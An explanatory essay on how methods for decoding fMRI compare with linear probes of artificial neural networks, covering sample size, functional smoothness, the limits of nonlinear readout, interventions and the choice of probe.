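fMRI studies often have fewer examples than voxels. In the thesis, each monkey contributed about 100 blocks of scanning, while most of the patches had more than 100 voxels, so a decoder could easily memorise its training examples. A layer of a language model may have 4,096 activations, but a researcher can run 100,000 texts through it. The shortage is usually of labels, especially for rare behaviour such as deception.

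Recording single neurons avoids pooling their activity but captures very few of them. *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* describes electrodes that record neurons during an fMRI scan, with their tips packed into roughly the volume of one voxel. The electrodes recorded 157 neurons in five macaques, between 13 and 44 per animal. When a decoder fails on such a sample, the electrodes may have missed the neurons that carry the information.

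Larger samples also make smaller differences from chance statistically significant. With two equally common categories and 100 test examples, a decoder needs an accuracy of about 58% to be significantly better than chance at the 5% level. With 10,000 examples, 50.8% is enough. In a noisy fMRI study, 58% may be a sign of information that the scanner mostly fails to detect, but in a network, 51% can be highly significant even though the property is barely decodable. Network researchers therefore learn more from comparing a probe with baselines, such as the same probe on networks with random weights, than from comparing it with chance.

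### Similar stimuli and similar patterns

fMRI scanners blur neural activity heavily, yet researchers still find that similar objects produce similar patterns. Guest and Love conclude that the brain must rely at least partly on codes that survive the blurring. For a code to survive, neurons with similar preferences need to cluster to some extent, as in the macaque study. The code also needs what they call functional smoothness, meaning that similar inputs lead to similar patterns. They measure it by correlating input similarity with pattern similarity across many pairs of inputs.

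A factorial code, for example, lacks functional smoothness. In one such code, three features A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and eight units output 1, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC.

| A, B, C | Outputs of the eight units |
|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1 |

Any two rows agree on four units and disagree on four, so their vectors are perpendicular. The first input differs from the second in one feature and from the third in all three, yet its vector is equally far from both of theirs. fMRI could never show that the first input is more like the second than the third.

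Exact measurement would only partly solve this problem. A linear probe that used only the second unit, which outputs A, would always be right. But suppose a researcher trains the probe on seven of the eight possible inputs, with the usual penalty on large weights. The probe's weight vector is then a combination of the seven training vectors. The eighth vector is perpendicular to all seven, so its weighted sum is zero and the probe's answer is no better than a guess. Linear probes therefore need some functional smoothness to generalise, even when they have access to every unit.

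Guest and Love found that functional smoothness in artificial networks with random weights fell from 0.86 at the first layer to 0.22 at the eighth. The size of the weights probably exaggerated the decline. Each unit summed 100 inputs using weights with a standard deviation of 1, so the sums had a standard deviation of about 10. The tanh function then squashes such large sums to almost exactly +1 or −1. Practitioners usually start with much smaller weights to avoid this.

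Guest and Love also showed 40 photographs to the trained image classifier Inception-v3, five each of banjos, guitars, mopeds, sports cars, lions, tigers, robins and partridges. At a middle layer, the pattern for a lion was more similar to a robin's than to a guitar's. At a later layer, the patterns for different lions were still similar, but a tiger's pattern was no more similar to a lion's than to a banjo's. They predict that fMRI will be less effective in brain regions that work like the later layers.

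Probes may decode a network's learned categories best from its later layers, as Alain and Bengio found in ResNet-50, but may do poorly there on anything broader. If the patterns for different categories are nearly perpendicular, a probe for "animal" trained on lions and robins could fail on tigers, for the same reason that the probe on the factorial code performed no better than chance. Testing the probe on new photographs of lions and robins would not reveal this failure.

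### What the next neuron could read

Neuroscientists often defend linear decoders as models of the brain's next processing step, and this argument also supports the decoder's dictum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas claim only that a neuron receiving enough of the pattern could read out linearly decodable information. In one respect, the argument suits artificial networks better than fMRI, because a probe can take exactly the same activations as the network's next layer, whereas no neuron takes voxels as its inputs.

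However, neurons can do more than add their inputs. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) point out in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that many computations in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs, are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1. One branch becomes active only when A − B is above ½, and another only when B − A is above ½. If the neuron adds up the two branches, it responds when exactly one of A and B is 1. This is the exclusive-or, which no linear probe on A and B can decode.

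The same is true of a transformer. Its layers all read from and add to a shared vector, h, at each token position. Part of each layer is an MLP, and a typical hidden unit in it computes

ReLU(w·h + b)

after the layer has rescaled h to a standard size. The expression in brackets has the same form as a linear probe, so linear decodability is a good guide to what one hidden unit can pick out in its first step. The whole MLP can use more, because two hidden units are enough to compute an exclusive-or, much as two ReLU units earlier detected whether a and b had the same sign.

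Attention is also nonlinear. An attention head sets how much one position draws on another by taking a weighted sum of each position's vector entries and multiplying the two sums. If the sums read out a feature that is +1 or −1 at each position, their product is positive when the two values match and negative when they differ. A linear probe cannot decode whether they match, even if it receives both vectors.

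Linearly decodable information is available to the next layer, but that layer may also use information that a linear probe can't decode, so a probe's failure to find information doesn't show that it is unavailable. The readout argument is strongest at the end of a language model, where each output score is a weighted sum of the activations.

### Connections and interventions

Network researchers can also check which directions a layer reads, because they know all its weights. If a probe's direction ŵ has a zero dot product with the input weights of every hidden unit in an MLP, moving h along ŵ affects that MLP only through the rescaling. Brain researchers can rarely check connections this precisely.

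The check has limited value. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, so the dot products will rarely be exactly zero even if the layer makes no real use of the property. A later layer may also read the direction from the shared vector. Even a complete wiring diagram doesn't explain behaviour by itself. Researchers have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

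Interventions are usually much more precise in networks than in brains. An electrode that stimulates part of AL would affect nearby neurons that respond most strongly to different men, because neurons there aren't clustered by identity. In a network, a researcher can change a single direction spread over thousands of units. But such interventions can show that a property matters without showing how the network processes it. Ivanova and colleagues note that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will impair a model even if it doesn't process parts of speech until several layers later.

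### Matching the probe to the question

Ivanova and colleagues advise researchers to decide what they want to learn before they choose a probe. One choice is the probe's direction. A decoder predicts a property from the activations, while an encoder predicts the activations from the property. The other choice is expressivity, meaning how complicated a relationship the probe can learn. They discuss five goals:

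| Goal | Direction | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a property is predictable at all, for instance whether activations leak a patient's sex | Decoder | No limit |
| Compare sets of features, such as the sounds of words and their grammar | Encoder | No limit in principle, but a flexible probe may hide the differences |
| Find activations to remove or change | Either | No theoretical limit |
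| Test whether the next layer could use a property | Decoder | Similar to the next layer's own computation |
| Discover how a layer arranges a property | Either | Simple, since the form of the probe is the hypothesis |

A decoder and an encoder can give different answers. The layer described earlier has two activations, 3s and c, where s and c are each +1 or −1. A decoder recovers both features perfectly, but an encoder that predicts the activations from s explains 90% of their variance, while one that uses c explains 10%. Ivanova and colleagues argue that the feature set that explains more variance is probably closer to what the system represents. That is a reasonable way to describe the layer's activity, but it doesn't show which feature matters more, because the network's outputs depended equally on s and c.

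Encoders also predict better with detailed feature sets. A list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict a language model's activations better than a list of grammatical labels, but it would explain very little about the model.

Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, apply similar reasoning to brain research and argue against a general preference for linear models. A linear model is useful for testing whether an early or a late layer of an artificial network better predicts activity in a visual area, because a very flexible model could turn the early layer's features into the late layer's and erase the difference. A doctor who wants to predict from a scan whether a patient will develop Alzheimer's disease doesn't have this reason to avoid nonlinear models. Ivanova and colleagues suggest measuring a model's complexity on a scale instead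 of sorting models into linear and nonlinear.

### Problems that remain with full access

Researchers with full access to a network still have to decide which questions to ask about it. He et al. recommend a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, which representations and steps it uses, and which physical parts carry them out. A cash register, for example, computes sums. It could represent numbers in decimal or binary form and carry out the steps with gears or silicon. He et al. argue that interpretability research has concentrated on the parts and neglected what the system computes. To study deception, researchers first need to define what counts as lying for an AI system and what purpose the lying serves, and they can't settle either point by recording more activations.

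They also caution that differences between biological and artificial networks may limit how much the two fields can learn from each other. Even a network built to imitate a brain may represent information in its own way. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) studied "digital twins" of the mouse visual cortex, which are artificial networks trained to predict how real neurons respond to video. They trained eight designs on the same recordings from three mice, then used linear probes to test what each design encoded.

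Designs that predicted the neurons better generally had more accurate probes, but two designs with almost equal predictions differed considerably:

| Measure | Design by Xu and colleagues | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and real responses | 0.527 | 0.533 |
| Probe accuracy for contrast | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Probe accuracy for orientation, eight angles | 0.776 | 0.614 |

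SqueezeNet's orientation score varied by about 0.09 across only three training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result shows why Lima and colleagues call prediction accuracy an incomplete test of a twin. They could measure every unit in both networks, but finding out which network, if either, encodes orientation as the mouse does would require more recordings from the mouse.
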